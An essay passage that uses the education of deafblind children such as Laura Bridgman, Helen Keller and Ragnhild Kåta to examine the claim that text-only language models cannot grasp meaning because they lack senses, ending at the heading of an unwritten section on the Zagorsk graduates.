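# What deafblind language learning shows about meaning in text-only language models

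## The claim that meaning needs the senses, and the people who can test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces fluent text after training on an enormous amount of writing. Some of these programs have learned only from writing, without pictures, sound or a body to act with. Many philosophers and scientists conclude that words cannot mean anything to such a program. Deafblind people and people born blind can help test that conclusion, because they learn and use words for things they have never perceived.

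Philosophers disagreed about whether thought needs the senses long before there were computers. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) quotes Aquinas, who held that it does: "There's nothing in the intellect that wasn't previously in the senses." Plato held that we can think before we have senses and a body, and Descartes that the pure intellect works without them. John Locke applied Aquinas's view to actual people, holding that someone blind from birth cannot understand colour, as the cognitive scientist Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*.

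Chalmers sets out and rejects the modern version of the argument. Its premises are that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them, and its conclusion is that language models lack genuine thought. The second premise is a general claim about thinkers, so human lives can count as evidence for or against it.

### How a text-only model learns

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how language models are trained. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers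 that determine how it calculates, to make that token slightly more probable in that place.

Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the next token is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.05, the usual penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability to 0.06 lowers the penalty to about 2.8. This calculation uses only text and involves no sensory contact with a kettle. Training repeats such small adjustments across hundreds of billions of words, and even models of the early 2020s, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, had more than 100 billion parameters to adjust.

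The result is a kind of map in which tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "kettle" should lie nearer to "saucepan" than to "treaty". Linguists in the 1950s proposed that a word's meaning shows in the words that occur around it. Distributional learning, which means learning about a word from those surrounding words, applies this idea on a very large scale. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty, and that a large model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language.

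The person has also had twenty years of other experience. A text-only model never receives light, sound, warmth or pressure, and during this training it never acts on an object and registers the result. It doesn't see the shapes of letters either. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) gives the example of a model that answered correctly that H is a standard letter of the English alphabet, then answered wrongly that it is not symmetric when folded along its horizontal axis. The model has only an arbitrary code number for the token and whatever people have written about the letter H, whereas a braille reader can feel a letter's shape.

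Developers usually train a language model further on people's ratings of its answers. This adds human judgement, but the model still doesn't sense the things it discusses. Multimodal models also learn from images or sound, typically by matching pictures with captions. The argument that meaning needs the senses therefore applies most strongly to text-only models.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

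The cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) gave the worry its standard name and illustration in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round, and you would never learn what any of them stands for.

Harnad says that learning Chinese from the dictionary as a second language would be very hard, though perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered dead languages and secret codes. They could do so because they already had a first language and knew the world the texts were about. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language, and he compares this task to the position of a machine that has only symbols.

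The symbol grounding problem is how symbols get their meaning if each is defined only by other symbols. Harnad wants the meaning to be intrinsic to the system. The words in a printed book mean something because readers bring meanings to them, and if a machine's words had meaning only in that way, their meaning would not be intrinsic to the machine either.

*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) concludes from the circle that definitions cannot supply the meanings of *all* words, so a learner must get some of them by other means, probably through direct sensing and acting. Definitions built from those words can then supply the rest, so not every word needs contact with the world. How many words a learner must start with is an empirical question. A deafblind learner may know "hot", "water" and "cup" by touch, and could learn "kettle" from a description without ever handling one.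 In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad observes that you can point to a cat but not to an "if", and he narrows the problem to content words, those that pick something out in the world.

His original target was the artificial intelligence of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A language model's vectors are not arbitrary labels like those symbols, because patterns of use have shaped them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a parallel problem still arises, because the vectors come from text and something has to connect them to the world. Researchers disagree about whether the text itself can make that connection. In their survey of the debate, Xie and Alanwar place the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on one side, who hold that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. On the other side they place Steven Piantadosi and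 Felix Hill, who hold that meaning lies largely in how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that text is rich in such relations.

### Five claims under one slogan

"Meaning needs the senses" can stand for at least five different claims.

- Meaning needs sight or hearing. *Metric-Topology Factorization* (2026), a paper on a computational theory of intelligence, describes this as a common intuition about language and rejects it.
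- Meaning needs some sensing and acting, through whatever channel. Harnad holds a version of this, and Chalmers quotes the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who say that word meaning in people and machines alike "must be grounded in perception and action".
- Only sensory words need the senses. On this view, which is close to Chalmers's own, a being without senses could think about numbers or causes but could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *loud* or *painful*.
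- Meaning needs shared activity with other speakers. Xie and Alanwar attribute a related view to Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who argue that shared experience of the world is what makes utterances meaningful.
- Meaning needs conscious experience. Harnad's later work separates the ability to use a sentence properly from a felt side, since it "feels like something" to understand that the cat is on the mat.

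A learner could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A robot with cameras and hands but no feelings would meet the requirement for sensing and acting but not the one for consciousness. (Harnad thinks present language models meet neither.) A child who handled objects for years but never met another speaker would have sensing and acting but no shared activity. Xie and Alanwar cite the history of Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that a community matters. Deaf children at a newly expanded school turned their separate home gestures into a structured language within two cohorts of pupils. This is good evidence about how a language comes into being, but weaker evidence about what a newcomer, such as a deafblind child or a language model, needs in order to learn one that already exists.

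Writers also use "meaning" in different ways, sometimes for reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, and sometimes for understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding that writers often confuse, and they restrict their argument to reference. They think a text-only model's internal states can be about things in the world, but they take no position on whether the model understands anything.

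### Who deafblind people are

The Nordic Welfare Centre's *Nordic definition of deafblindness* describes a combined loss of sight and hearing so severe that the impaired senses can hardly compensate for each other. A deaf person can follow a conversation by watching a signer and a blind person by listening, but a deafblind person may not see or hear well enough to do either. This is why the definition treats deafblindness as a distinct disability.

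Total loss of both sight and hearing is rare, even among deafblind people. The National Center on Deafblindness' *2023 National Deafblind Child Count Report* (2025) lists 11,134 deafblind children in the United States on 1 December 2023, about 1% of whom were both totally blind and profoundly deaf. The rest had some sight or hearing, and even a little of either may let a child recognise faces, follow signs at close range or make out some speech. For the share of the whole population that is deafblind, the World Federation of the Deafblind (2023) gives a range of 0.2% to 2%, depending on the threshold used. In its surveys, an average of 0.21% of people had the severe form, and deafblindness became much more common with age, so a great many deafblind people had a full language long before they lost either sense.

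Age at onset therefore matters here. The University Hospital of North Norway counts deafblindness as congenital if it occurs before the child has developed language, and as acquired if it comes later. Inherited syndromes, infections in pregnancy and complications of premature birth can cause it early, while meningitis or a head injury can cause it at any age. The American author Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman, who was educated half a century before her, both lost their sight and hearing to illness as very small children, so they fall near the line between the two groups.

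The National Center on Deafblindness' *Deafblindness Overview* says that for a child with no sight or hearing at all, experience reaches "only as far as the fingertips can reach". That child still has many other senses. The Nordic definition lists touch, smell, taste, the sense of movement, the felt position of the limbs, and haptic perception, which means exploring an object by handling it. Pain, hunger, temperature and balance belong on the list too, although balance can also be impaired because the inner ear serves both balance and hearing. Chalmers insists that bodily senses count as senses in this debate, and a defender of sensory grounding would seem to have little reason to exclude them. A deafblind child who is hungry, finds a spoon, lifts it and tastes porridge has sensed and acted in the full meaning of the words.

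### What a counterexample can prove

If understanding needs X, then everyone who understands must have X. One person who understands without X is enough to refute the claim, however unusual that person is. It also doesn't matter how much teaching the person needed, unless the claim was about what happens without teaching.

A person is a counterexample only if she really lacks X and really understands. For some versions of the claim, she must never have had X. Chalmers states the thesis he attacks as "thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense", so someone who went blind at ten is not a counterexample to a version of that thesis about sight. A person who only repeats other people's words in the right places is not evidence against the claim either, and critics have said that deafblind and blind speakers do just this.

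A deafblind child's success in learning language shows that learning was possible, but a failure is much harder to interpret because it may have causes other than the missing senses. The *Deafblindness Overview* reports that 87% of deafblind children in the United States have at least one further disability and 64% have a cognitive one, often from the same cause as their deafblindness. Other children may never have had a teacher who knew how to teach them.

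A deafblind person's success in learning language doesn't show whether the senses they still have were necessary. *Metric-Topology Factorization* moves from Keller's success to the conclusion that intelligence does not depend "on any specific sensory modality". This may well be right if it means that no single sense is indispensable, but Keller's case alone cannot establish it, because she never lacked touch. In the scene the paper analyses, water runs over one of her hands while her teacher spells the word into the other, so she receives both the thing and its name through touch. Even if people could do without any one sense, it would not follow that they could do without all of them at once, just as a person can survive the loss of either kidney but not of both.

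*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) argues that if language depended on vision, children blind from birth should show substantial delays. It finds no straightforward support for this prediction, although timing varies between children and there are some narrow deficits. The paper attributes this to hearing, touch and social contact, which compensate for the lack of sight. This is evidence against a special role for sight, but it does not suggest that a learner could manage without any of these channels.

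A text-only model's only input is language. Trott says the comparison does not liken blind people to language models. Blind people are evidence about the premise that understanding requires a certain sense. If they understand without that sense, the premise is false, and nobody can use it to argue that a machine doesn't understand. Refuting the broader claim that meaning needs *some* sensing would require a person who understood despite never having had any sense, including bodily senses. Chalmers knows of no one born without any working senses, and he thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. His case against the broader claim therefore rests on imagined beings, and evidence from actual people can at most show how little sensing is enough for understanding.

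## How deafblind children are taught a first language through touch

A hearing child picks up her first language from the talk around her all day. A deafblind child receives words only when somebody puts them into her hands, so her teacher has to decide which words to teach first and which to add next. Several of these teachers kept notes that let us follow how a child came to understand words that had meant nothing to her.

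The French philosopher Denis Diderot proposed the basic idea in 1749, suggesting that someone could trace letters on a deafblind child's hands and always give them the same meaning (quoted in Bakhurst and Padden, 1991, *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*). He did not explain the hardest step, which is how a child without any language discovers that a pattern in her palm stands for anything at all. At first, the pattern is no more informative to her than the characters in Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

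### Howe and Laura Bridgman

Samuel Gridley Howe, a doctor, ran the school for blind children in Boston that became the Perkins Institution. In October 1837 he took in Laura Bridgman, who was nearly eight. A fever had destroyed her sight, her hearing and most of her sense of smell when she was about two. Charles Dickens visited the school in 1842 and reprinted Howe's reports on her in *American Notes*. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov, who taught deafblind children, quotes the same reports at length in *Awakening to Life* (1974).

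Before she arrived, Bridgman had learned the shape, weight and warmth of everything she could reach at home. She followed her mother about the house, felt her mother's hands and arms as she worked, and copied what she did. She learned to sew and knit this way before she knew any words. She also had a few signs of her own. Howe considered adding to these, which he thought would be easy but "very ineffectual", because every new thing would need a new sign. He chose letters instead because, although they would be much harder to teach, a small set of them can spell anything.

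He began by sticking labels on ordinary objects such as a key, a spoon and a knife. Each label gave the object's name in a raised print he had designed. The print had no capitals or flourishes, and some letters were angular and others rounded so that a finger could tell them apart. Bridgman felt each object and its label together. At first she probably took the raised lines on the spoon to be part of it, like its handle, but she soon noticed that they differed from the lines on the key.

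Next Howe gave her the labels loose, and she learned to lay each one on its object. He corrected her when she was wrong and patted her head when she was right. She could do all this by remembering which labels and objects she had felt together, without understanding that a label stood for anything. Howe thought so too, and compared her success so far to that of "a very knowing dog" learning tricks.

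The teacher then split the words into separate letters. He set the letters of a name she knew side by side, mixed them, and had her rebuild it. She discovered that every label was made from the same 26 shapes. Before long she was also spelling the names of things that were not in front of her, and then either received the thing or went to find it. This was a different kind of task, because she had no label to copy and no object to match. It also gave her a reason to spell, since she could now get something she wanted by spelling its name.

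Finger-spelling came last, about three months after lessons began. The speller makes a hand shape for each letter, and a deafblind person reads the shapes by feeling them. In one lesson Howe describes, Bridgman examined a pencil and got an idea of its use, then held her teacher's hand and felt the fingers form each letter of the word. She spelled the word back on her own fingers, set it in metal type, and put the type against the pencil to make sure she had it right.

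The slow part had come before that, during what Howe calls "many weeks of apparently unprofitable labour". He writes that Bridgman then began to realize she could make a sign for something in her own mind and show it to another mind, and that he could almost fix the moment when this happened. Meshcheryakov doubts that there was such a moment. He thinks Howe looked for one because Howe believed in an immortal soul that words could awaken. According to the Disability History Museum's introduction to his 1838 report on Bridgman, Howe did hope to learn from her education how people acquire language and religious feeling. His "almost" is also a reason for caution, since a teacher who sees a pupil's face change over several days of lessons could easily remember it later as a single event.

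In his report for 1840, reprinted in *Laura Bridgman* (1873), Howe wrote that Bridgman finger-spelled very quickly, knew the names of all common objects and used adjectives. She also kept a daily diary, which her teachers went over with her to improve her English.

Howe later left out the labels when he taught Oliver Caswell, who had lost his hearing and then his sight after scarlet fever at the age of three. He put the boy's hand on a key, a cup or a mug and then let him feel the letters on his fingers. Caswell copied more than half a dozen letters in half an hour and laughed each time he got one right, but Howe could see that he was only imitating movements and treated touching the key as part of the game. After many repetitions, the boy began to pick out the right object when Howe spelled its name. Choosing the object is much better evidence of understanding than copying the letters, since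 a child can copy letters without knowing what they are for.

Meshcheryakov thinks Caswell's education never really succeeded. He blames the missing labels and Howe's decision to replace the boy's gestures, such as a wavy hand movement for a ship, instead of building on them. He also mentions that Howe handed the boy over to another teacher, which could have mattered just as much.

### Sullivan and Helen Keller

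About forty years after Dickens published his book, Helen Keller's mother read it and wrote to the Perkins Institution for help. The school sent Anne Sullivan, a twenty-year-old graduate. Sullivan had been blind until an operation restored part of her sight. She had lived at the school with Bridgman for six years and spent six months studying Howe's notes. She reached the Kellers' home in Alabama on 3 March 1887.

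Keller was six, and had been deaf and blind since an illness at about eighteen months. Like Bridgman, she had spent years holding on to her mother's skirts and feeling what her mother's hands did, but she had more gestures than Bridgman. She nodded and shook her head, pushed people away or pulled them towards her, and mimed cutting bread. She communicated most regularly with Martha Washington, the daughter of the family's Black cook, who was about three years older. The two girls kneaded dough, ground coffee and hunted for guinea-fowl eggs together, and Keller could use signs to tell Martha not to carry an egg in case she dropped it. Meshcheryakov thinks Martha could fairly be called Keller's first teacher. Keller had also worked out that other people used their mouths for what she did with her hands. She would stand between two people who were talking, touch their lips, move her own, and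 become furious when nothing happened.

Keller already understood that one person can tell another something, so Sullivan had to teach her words. On the first day Sullivan put a doll in Keller's arms and spelled "doll" into her palm, and soon afterwards she did the same with a piece of cake. Howe had used this method with Caswell, but with labels. Keller's behaviour immediately got in the way. Her family had always given in to her, and she took food from other people's plates and hit anyone who stopped her, so Sullivan moved with her into a separate building to get some control. Keller noticed that certain finger movements were followed by cake, but she still used her own gestures when she wanted something and spelled words only in lessons.

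Sullivan kept count of Keller's words in her letters and reports that spring. By 20 March Keller could match twelve spelled words with objects. By 1 April she had 25 nouns and 4 verbs, eight of which she had learned that day. She was stuck on "mug" and "milk", and mimed drinking when she spelled either of them. The mug, the milk and the drinking always came together, so she couldn't tell from what she felt which part of the event each word named. A doll presents less of this difficulty, if any.

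On the morning of 5 April, Keller asked for the name of water while she was washing. Sullivan thought the new word might help to sort out the other two. She took Keller to the pump, had her hold a mug under the spout, and spelled "water" into her free hand as cold water filled the mug and ran over the hand holding it. Keller dropped the mug and stood still. She spelled the word several times, then asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and finally for Sullivan's. Within a few hours she had about thirty new words, including "door", "open", "shut" and "give".

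Keller told the story differently in her autobiography, *The Story of My Life*, published sixteen years later. In her version, she confuses "mug" with "water", not with "milk", and she and Sullivan have already quarrelled about it that day. Sullivan tries to show her that "doll" applies to both a new doll and an old rag one, and Keller smashes the new doll on the floor. At the pump, someone else draws the water, and Keller is not holding a mug. Sullivan's version is safer to rely on for what happened, since she wrote it down within a day. Only Keller could report what it felt like, but she was six, had almost no language to help her fix the memory, and had many years in which other people could tell her the story.

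The two accounts agree on the important part, that Keller felt water on one hand while the word was spelled into the other. They also agree that she learned there that everything has a name. Keller thought this was the key to her later success, and *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007) analyses that belief in computational terms.

Keller was learning words before the pump, and Sullivan's own figures for this count against popular versions, such as the play *The Miracle Worker*, that make the pump the beginning of her mental life. "Water" was already on her list of words at the end of March, along with "eye", "finger", "toe" and "head", four words Keller had asked for herself. Her learning had also sped up before the pump, from 12 words in the first seventeen days to 17 in the next twelve. On 5 April she seems to have started applying more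 widely an idea she was already using for some things. Meshcheryakov, who dislikes the notion of an awakening, accepts that there is a leap of this kind. He says that once deafblind children realise that words can stand for objects, they usually want the name of everything they meet.

Sullivan changed her method five days later. She had watched Keller's cousin, a girl of fifteen months, point to her nose or take a flower to her mother when asked, though the girl did not yet say any of the words. Sullivan concluded that children understand a great deal of talk before they produce any. She decided to stop giving regular lessons and instead talk into Keller's hand in whole sentences all day, as people talk into a baby's ears, using gestures to fill out the meaning. By 24 April Keller knew more than a hundred words. She had learned at least two a day since the day at the pump, a good pace but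 far below the thirty of that day, which therefore looks like a burst rather than the start of a steady rate.

Sullivan was careful not to overstate how much of the sentences Keller understood. If she spelled "Get your hat and we will go to walk", Keller fetched her hat, but Sullivan noted that the words "hat" and "walk" alone would have had the same effect. Keller's own messages were single words combined with gestures, such as "milk" with a gesture to mean she wanted more milk.

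Keller learned to build sentences partly with raised labels, a tool Howe had used earlier. In her autobiography she describes being given slips of card with a printed word on each. She would put the slip "doll" on her doll, lay the doll on the bed, and arrange "is", "on" and "bed" beside it. Once she pinned "girl" to her pinafore and stood in the wardrobe, with "is", "in" and "wardrobe" set out on the shelf. Howe's labels had tied one word to one object, but here a word like "on", which has no object of its own, got its meaning from an arrangement Keller had made herself and could feel. "Is", like Harnad's "if", refers to nothing that can be touched or pointed to, but it gained at least a regular place in these arrangements. Objects cannot be arranged in this way to show the meaning of a word such as "love", which gave Keller trouble later.

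Sullivan came to believe that language teaching fails when the child has nothing to say. She saw no point in making a child spell out set sentences about a cat or a bird if there was "nothing in the child's mind to communicate". She dropped grammar lessons, and she waited until Keller was eager to tell her something but lacked the words before supplying them.

Meshcheryakov admires all this but objects to Sullivan's belief that a sentence repeated many times a day would eventually impress itself on Keller's brain, even if she didn't yet understand it. He argues that repetition is useless until the child has an image of the thing, meaning a working idea of it formed by handling it, and unnecessary after that. Keller's progress can't show which of them was right. Sullivan repeated sentences while she and Keller were walking, eating and handling the things she was talking about, so Keller nearly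 always had both the repetition and the image.

### Hofgaard and Ragnhild Kåta

At about the same time, a Norwegian teacher, Elias Hofgaard, was teaching a deafblind girl, Ragnhild Kåta, to speak, and he did not begin with meaning. She had lost her sight, hearing, taste and smell at the age of three, and lived at home until she was fourteen. Meshcheryakov, drawing on a congress paper, writes that when she entered school at fifteen she would sit in one spot all day, groaning now and then, and that she stamped, roared and scratched if anyone came near.

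According to Disability Throughout History's online biography *Ragnhild Kåta*, Hofgaard first had to calm Kåta, because any touch alarmed her, and he began formal teaching only after she had learned to trust him. At the time, schools for deaf children had to choose between signing and speech, and Hofgaard used speech. He had succeeded with some very talented deaf pupils, but his colleagues were surprised that he planned to try it with a girl who couldn't see his lips.

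A deafblind pupil can follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. She feels the movement of the lips and jaw, the puffs of breath and the vibration in the throat, and tries to reproduce them in her own mouth and throat. Kåta practised single sounds this way, and then whole words, before Hofgaard attached any meaning to them. Bridgman and Caswell had also handled words as mere shapes for a while, but their teachers always had the key or the spoon at hand.

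Of these children, Kåta therefore comes nearest to a text-only model, which learns only the form of language. The comparison is loose because she practised words one at a time, while a model can learn from the words around each word. This stage therefore probably taught her much less about meaning than text teaches a model. She also had a second stage, which a text-only model never has, in which her teacher connected the words she could say with things she could touch. Her case is good evidence that a child who learns form first can still learn meaning later, but it isn't evidence that form alone would have been enough.

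Kåta did learn to speak. In 1890 Mrs Lamson, a former teacher of Bridgman's, came back from Scandinavia and told Keller about her. Keller writes in her autobiography that she was "on fire with eagerness" to speak too. On 26 March she began lessons with Sarah Fuller, the head of a school for deaf children in Boston, who let her feel the position of her lips and tongue. Keller learned six sounds in the first hour. By then she had been using finger-spelled English for three years, so she could use each new sound in words she already understood, whereas Kåta had learned to make the sounds before she understood the words.

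### Meshcheryakov and the children at Zagorsk

Meshcheryakov thought that teaching a deafblind child should not start with speech or labels. He worked at a home for deafblind children that opened in 1963 in Zagorsk, near Moscow, and his book draws on the teaching of about fifty pupils there and in an experimental group. Four of his oldest pupils graduated in psychology from Moscow University in 1977, although critics later disputed how deafblind they had been.

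Meshcheryakov had learned his basic techniques from an older teacher, Ivan Sokolyansky, and his theory from the school of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. According to Bakhurst and Padden, that school held that a child acquires a mind by adopting other people's ways of acting. Meshcheryakov therefore thought that the deafblind child did not yet have a human mind, and that the teacher's job was to help one form. Diderot, by contrast, had imagined that the child already had a mind, shut in for lack of a channel.

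Meshcheryakov reports that it doesn't work to begin by handing an untrained deafblind child one object after another to feel. She drops a pencil or a box of matches without exploring it, because it has no place in anything she does. Yet she will energetically examine a feeding teat that is blocked, or a spoon whose shape has changed. He concluded that children become curious about objects through needs that objects help to satisfy, so he started with food.

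One of the hardest cases was Nina H., who had lost her sight and hearing after meningitis at eight months. When Meshcheryakov first studied her, after she turned four, she rocked back and forth for hours, would hold nothing but her dummy, and fought being fed. Nurses sometimes laid her on her back and poured the food into her mouth. He changed the feeding in very small steps. The teacher poured in the first spoonful as before. She put the second into Nina's mouth but held it there until Nina took the food off with her upper lip. Later the teacher stopped the spoon at Nina's lips, so that she had to lean forward and suck the food in. Then she touched the spoon to different places on Nina's lips, so that Nina had to find it. The teachers also tried to get her to respond to the smell and warmth of the food before it reached her. In the end Nina rested her hand on the adult's as it carried the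 spoon, in preparation for feeding herself.

Meshcheryakov expresses the principle as an equation, *a* + *c* = 1, where *a* is the adult's share of an action and *c* is the child's. As teaching progresses, *a* falls from 1 to 0 and *c* rises from 0 to 1. The total has to stay at 1 because the action must succeed each time. If the adult withdraws faster than the child takes over, the food never arrives and the child has no reason to go on. If the adult still does everything after the child makes a first faint movement of her own, the child may stop making it.

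Children learned to dress in the same way. Volodya T. had lost his sight and the last of his hearing before he was four, and for a time he fought anyone who undressed him, as if he feared losing his clothes for good. His father took the boy's hands in his own and undressed himself first. After that Volodya let himself be undressed, and later he followed his father's hands without being held. He became a tireless imitator. He once held a newspaper in front of his face for over half an hour because the adult beside him was doing so, and checked now and then that the adult hadn't stopped. Meshcheryakov observes that a child who copies a reader before he can read is imitating the holding of a book. A child can copy the outward form of an action without understanding it, just as he can with a word.

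The child starts to learn language while sharing these tasks with an adult. Bakhurst and Padden describe how the adult comes to start an action, such as putting on trousers, and leave the child to continue. The child can do most of it but gets stuck on the difficult parts. Because they now divide the work, each must let the other know whose turn it is and what comes next. The task also gives them a way to communicate. When the adult begins a movement and pauses, the child can tell from the start of the movement what to do.

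The first gestures are pieces of the actions they stand for. A cupped hand raised to the mouth means drinking, hands drawn up from ankle to waist mean putting on trousers, and the movements of putting on a coat mean going outside. Adult and child gradually shorten and simplify them. At first, lifting a cupped hand is just the first part of drinking. The child has to learn that she can make a gesture without carrying out the action. She can then use the cupped hand to ask for a drink, or to say that she had one this morning.

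The teacher introduces spelled words as a second set of signs for things the child can already name with gestures. The teacher shows by a sign that an object has another name, then uses the spelled word in sentences otherwise made of gestures. In a request, for example, "give" might be a gesture and "ball" a spelled word. The child learns each word whole, as one more hand movement, without yet knowing that it is made of letters. In Meshcheryakov's method, she learns the alphabet only when she has several dozen words, and braille after that. She learns grammar by reading short texts about events she took part in and writing similar ones herself. She studies speech in separate lessons, so that poor articulation doesn't hold her back in everything else.

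Two of his pupils show how quickly children could learn signs. Both had some sight after operations, which must have helped. Lena G. arrived at almost two and had about thirty signs by the end of her second year at the home. By the end of her third, she had close to ninety and a few spelled words, such as "doll", "tea" and "soup". She forgot nearly all the spelled words during a summer at home, when nobody practised with her, but relearned them quickly. Elena B. came at four with signs of her own. She had more than thirty within two months and ninety by the end of her first year, and could use them to describe things that had happened to her.

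Meshcheryakov's "images" need not resemble pictures. *On the Work of Meshcheryakov*, an afterword to his research, describes how a deafblind girl called Julia walked along a ravine and afterwards modelled its outline in plasticine. She had never seen the ravine's shape, and reproduced it from the path her body had taken.

The method did not work with everyone. Children who were given bricks or beads to thread before they could look after themselves only became hostile to lessons. Those whom Meshcheryakov classed as severely retarded could learn a few signs for bodily needs but never used them unprompted, so shared activity was evidently not enough by itself. Meshcheryakov's friend, the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, nevertheless claimed that the work at Zagorsk proved that nothing in the human mind is inborn. Bakhurst and Padden reject this, and they seem clearly right, because a child with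 inborn abilities that had gone unused for lack of stimulation would also respond to good teaching in just the way Meshcheryakov describes.

### Must teaching speech first fail?

Meshcheryakov argues against starting with speech because he holds that a word means something to a child only if it calls up an image of what it stands for. Children form such images by using things, at first together with an adult. An untrained deafblind child has hardly any, so she can store and repeat the words she learns but not understand them. Meshcheryakov says that some teachers had trained pupils "circus-style" to utter a few phrases, and that those pupils remained helpless. He would therefore teach self-care first, then gestures, finger-spelling and speech, and is "firmly convinced" that reversing this order must end in failure.

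Kåta, who appears in his own book, is a counterexample. He uses her to show how badly off a deafblind child is before teaching, and adds that she developed faster than the average deafblind pupil once teaching began. He does not mention that her teacher began with speech.

He might answer that Kåta already had plenty of images from three years of sight and hearing and eleven more of touch. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with his other claims. He holds that a small child who goes deaf and blind is liable to lose the images she had, and he describes Kåta at fifteen as taking no interest in anything around her. He could more easily point to the time Hofgaard spent calming her and winning her trust. When she let Hofgaard guide her hand to his throat and then tried to do what he was doing, she was already sharing an activity with him. But he thought training with spoons and trousers had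 to come first, and Hofgaard's early work with her was not that training.

The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a child may need some experience of a thing by the time its name comes to mean something to her, even if she learned to produce the name long before. Kåta fits this, and so does Caswell, who copied letters happily before he connected them with the key. When these children came to understand their words, they all had many things they could touch and connect the words with.

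Meshcheryakov's order may still be the better one for most pupils. Hofgaard had tried his method on children he considered very talented, and Kåta was fifteen. At four, Nina H. would not hold a toy and cried when anyone kept touching her, so she probably would not have sat through an hour of practising consonants with her hand on a stranger's jaw.

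## How far the record reaches: age at onset, remaining senses and people born deafblind

Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, and Kåta until she was three. By nineteen months most children understand many words and say a few. Someone who holds that meaning needs sight or hearing could therefore reply that these pupils got what they needed before they fell ill, and that their teachers only revived it. People who never had either sense would be a better test, but hardly any of the famous pupils were born deafblind.

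Most of the facts in the table below come from *The development of education for deaf-blind people* by Enerstvedt, a Norwegian sociologist who worked in a school for deaf and deafblind children.

| Person | Age at loss of sight and hearing | What remained | Age at first teaching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Brace | 4 | No useful sight or hearing reported | About 17 | Signed by touch; learned very little written English |
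| Laura Bridgman | 2 | Saw large bright objects until about 8; very little smell | Nearly 8 | Read, wrote and kept a diary |
| Ragnhild Kåta | 3 | No sight, hearing or smell | 14 | Spoke, read speech by touch, read braille |
| Helen Keller | 19 months | No useful sight; probably a little hearing | 6 | University degree; many books |
| Marie Heurtin | From birth, by most accounts | No useful sight or hearing reported | 10 | Signed, finger-spelled, read braille |
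| Olga Skorokhodova | Accounts range from early childhood to 12 | Perhaps some hearing for several years | About 9 or later | Higher education; research and books |
| The four Zagorsk graduates | After infancy for three of the four | Too little sight and hearing for ordinary lessons | In childhood | Psychology degrees in 1977 |

Nobody tested most of these people's senses properly when they were small, so the third column is partly guesswork. Enerstvedt concludes that Keller had no usable sight but could probably hear a little, beyond feeling vibrations. Bridgman seemed to get some sensation from large, bright things until she was about eight. When the psychologist G. Stanley Hall tested her in 1878, he found her completely blind and deaf, though she recognised people's footsteps and said she heard "through her feet". The girls could hardly have learned much language from so little sight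 or hearing, although any hearing Keller had may have helped her when she learned to speak.

The age at onset can be just as uncertain. Skorokhodova, the best-known deafblind writer in the Soviet Union, wrote that meningitis took her sight in early infancy and her hearing later. Enerstvedt puts the loss at five, but he also quotes two Russian writers who say she was at least eight and a half. They mention another account in which she went blind at five and completely deaf seven years later. If that account is right, she still had some hearing in 1923, when Sokolyansky opened the clinic in Kharkov where he taught her.

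An extra year of sight and hearing didn't guarantee more progress. Oliver Caswell and Lucy Reed, another of Howe's pupils, both lost their hearing at three, a year later than Bridgman. According to the historian Harlan Lane, whom Enerstvedt cites, Caswell learned about a hundred nouns and a few adjectives, and Reed learned less. Starting school late, at twelve and fourteen, may explain some of this, but Kåta also started at fourteen and made more progress.

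Kåta's case also gives little support to the idea that her teacher revived a language she already had. She kept one phrase from before her illness, a dialect form of "it is awful", but she said it both when she was sad and when she was glad, so it had become a general exclamation. Three years of hearing could still have prepared her brain for language in ways that her few remaining words didn't show. She was also in a better state before teaching than Meshcheryakov suggests when he describes her as roaring and scratching. Enerstvedt calls his description exaggerated and prefers a Norwegian source that says she was kind, gentle, merry and able to knit.

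The table lists Julia Brace as a partial failure, but she was one only if the measure is written English. She lived at a school for deaf pupils in Hartford, Connecticut, and learned their sign language by resting her open palms on the signer's hands. When she was thirty-four, Howe arranged for her to come to Boston and learn letters as Bridgman had. After a year she knew the spelled names of a few objects, and Howe concluded that she was too old. Lane objects that Howe had cut her off from everyone who knew her language. Lane tells the story in the voice of a deaf teacher at Hartford, so it is hard to separate his facts from his invention, as Enerstvedt warns. But his objection is a good one, because Brace's lack of progress in a second language, at thirty-five and among strangers, doesn't show that she couldn't learn language.

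Marie Heurtin is the most important case here because accounts say she was born deaf and blind. Nuns at a convent school near Poitiers, France, began teaching her when she was ten, and she learned to sign, finger-spell and read braille. When she was born in 1885, doctors had no reliable way to measure a baby's hearing, so she may have had some at first. Her case is strong evidence that a child can learn language without any earlier period of ordinary sight and hearing, but it is only one case, from a time of poor records.

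### The dispute over the Zagorsk graduates

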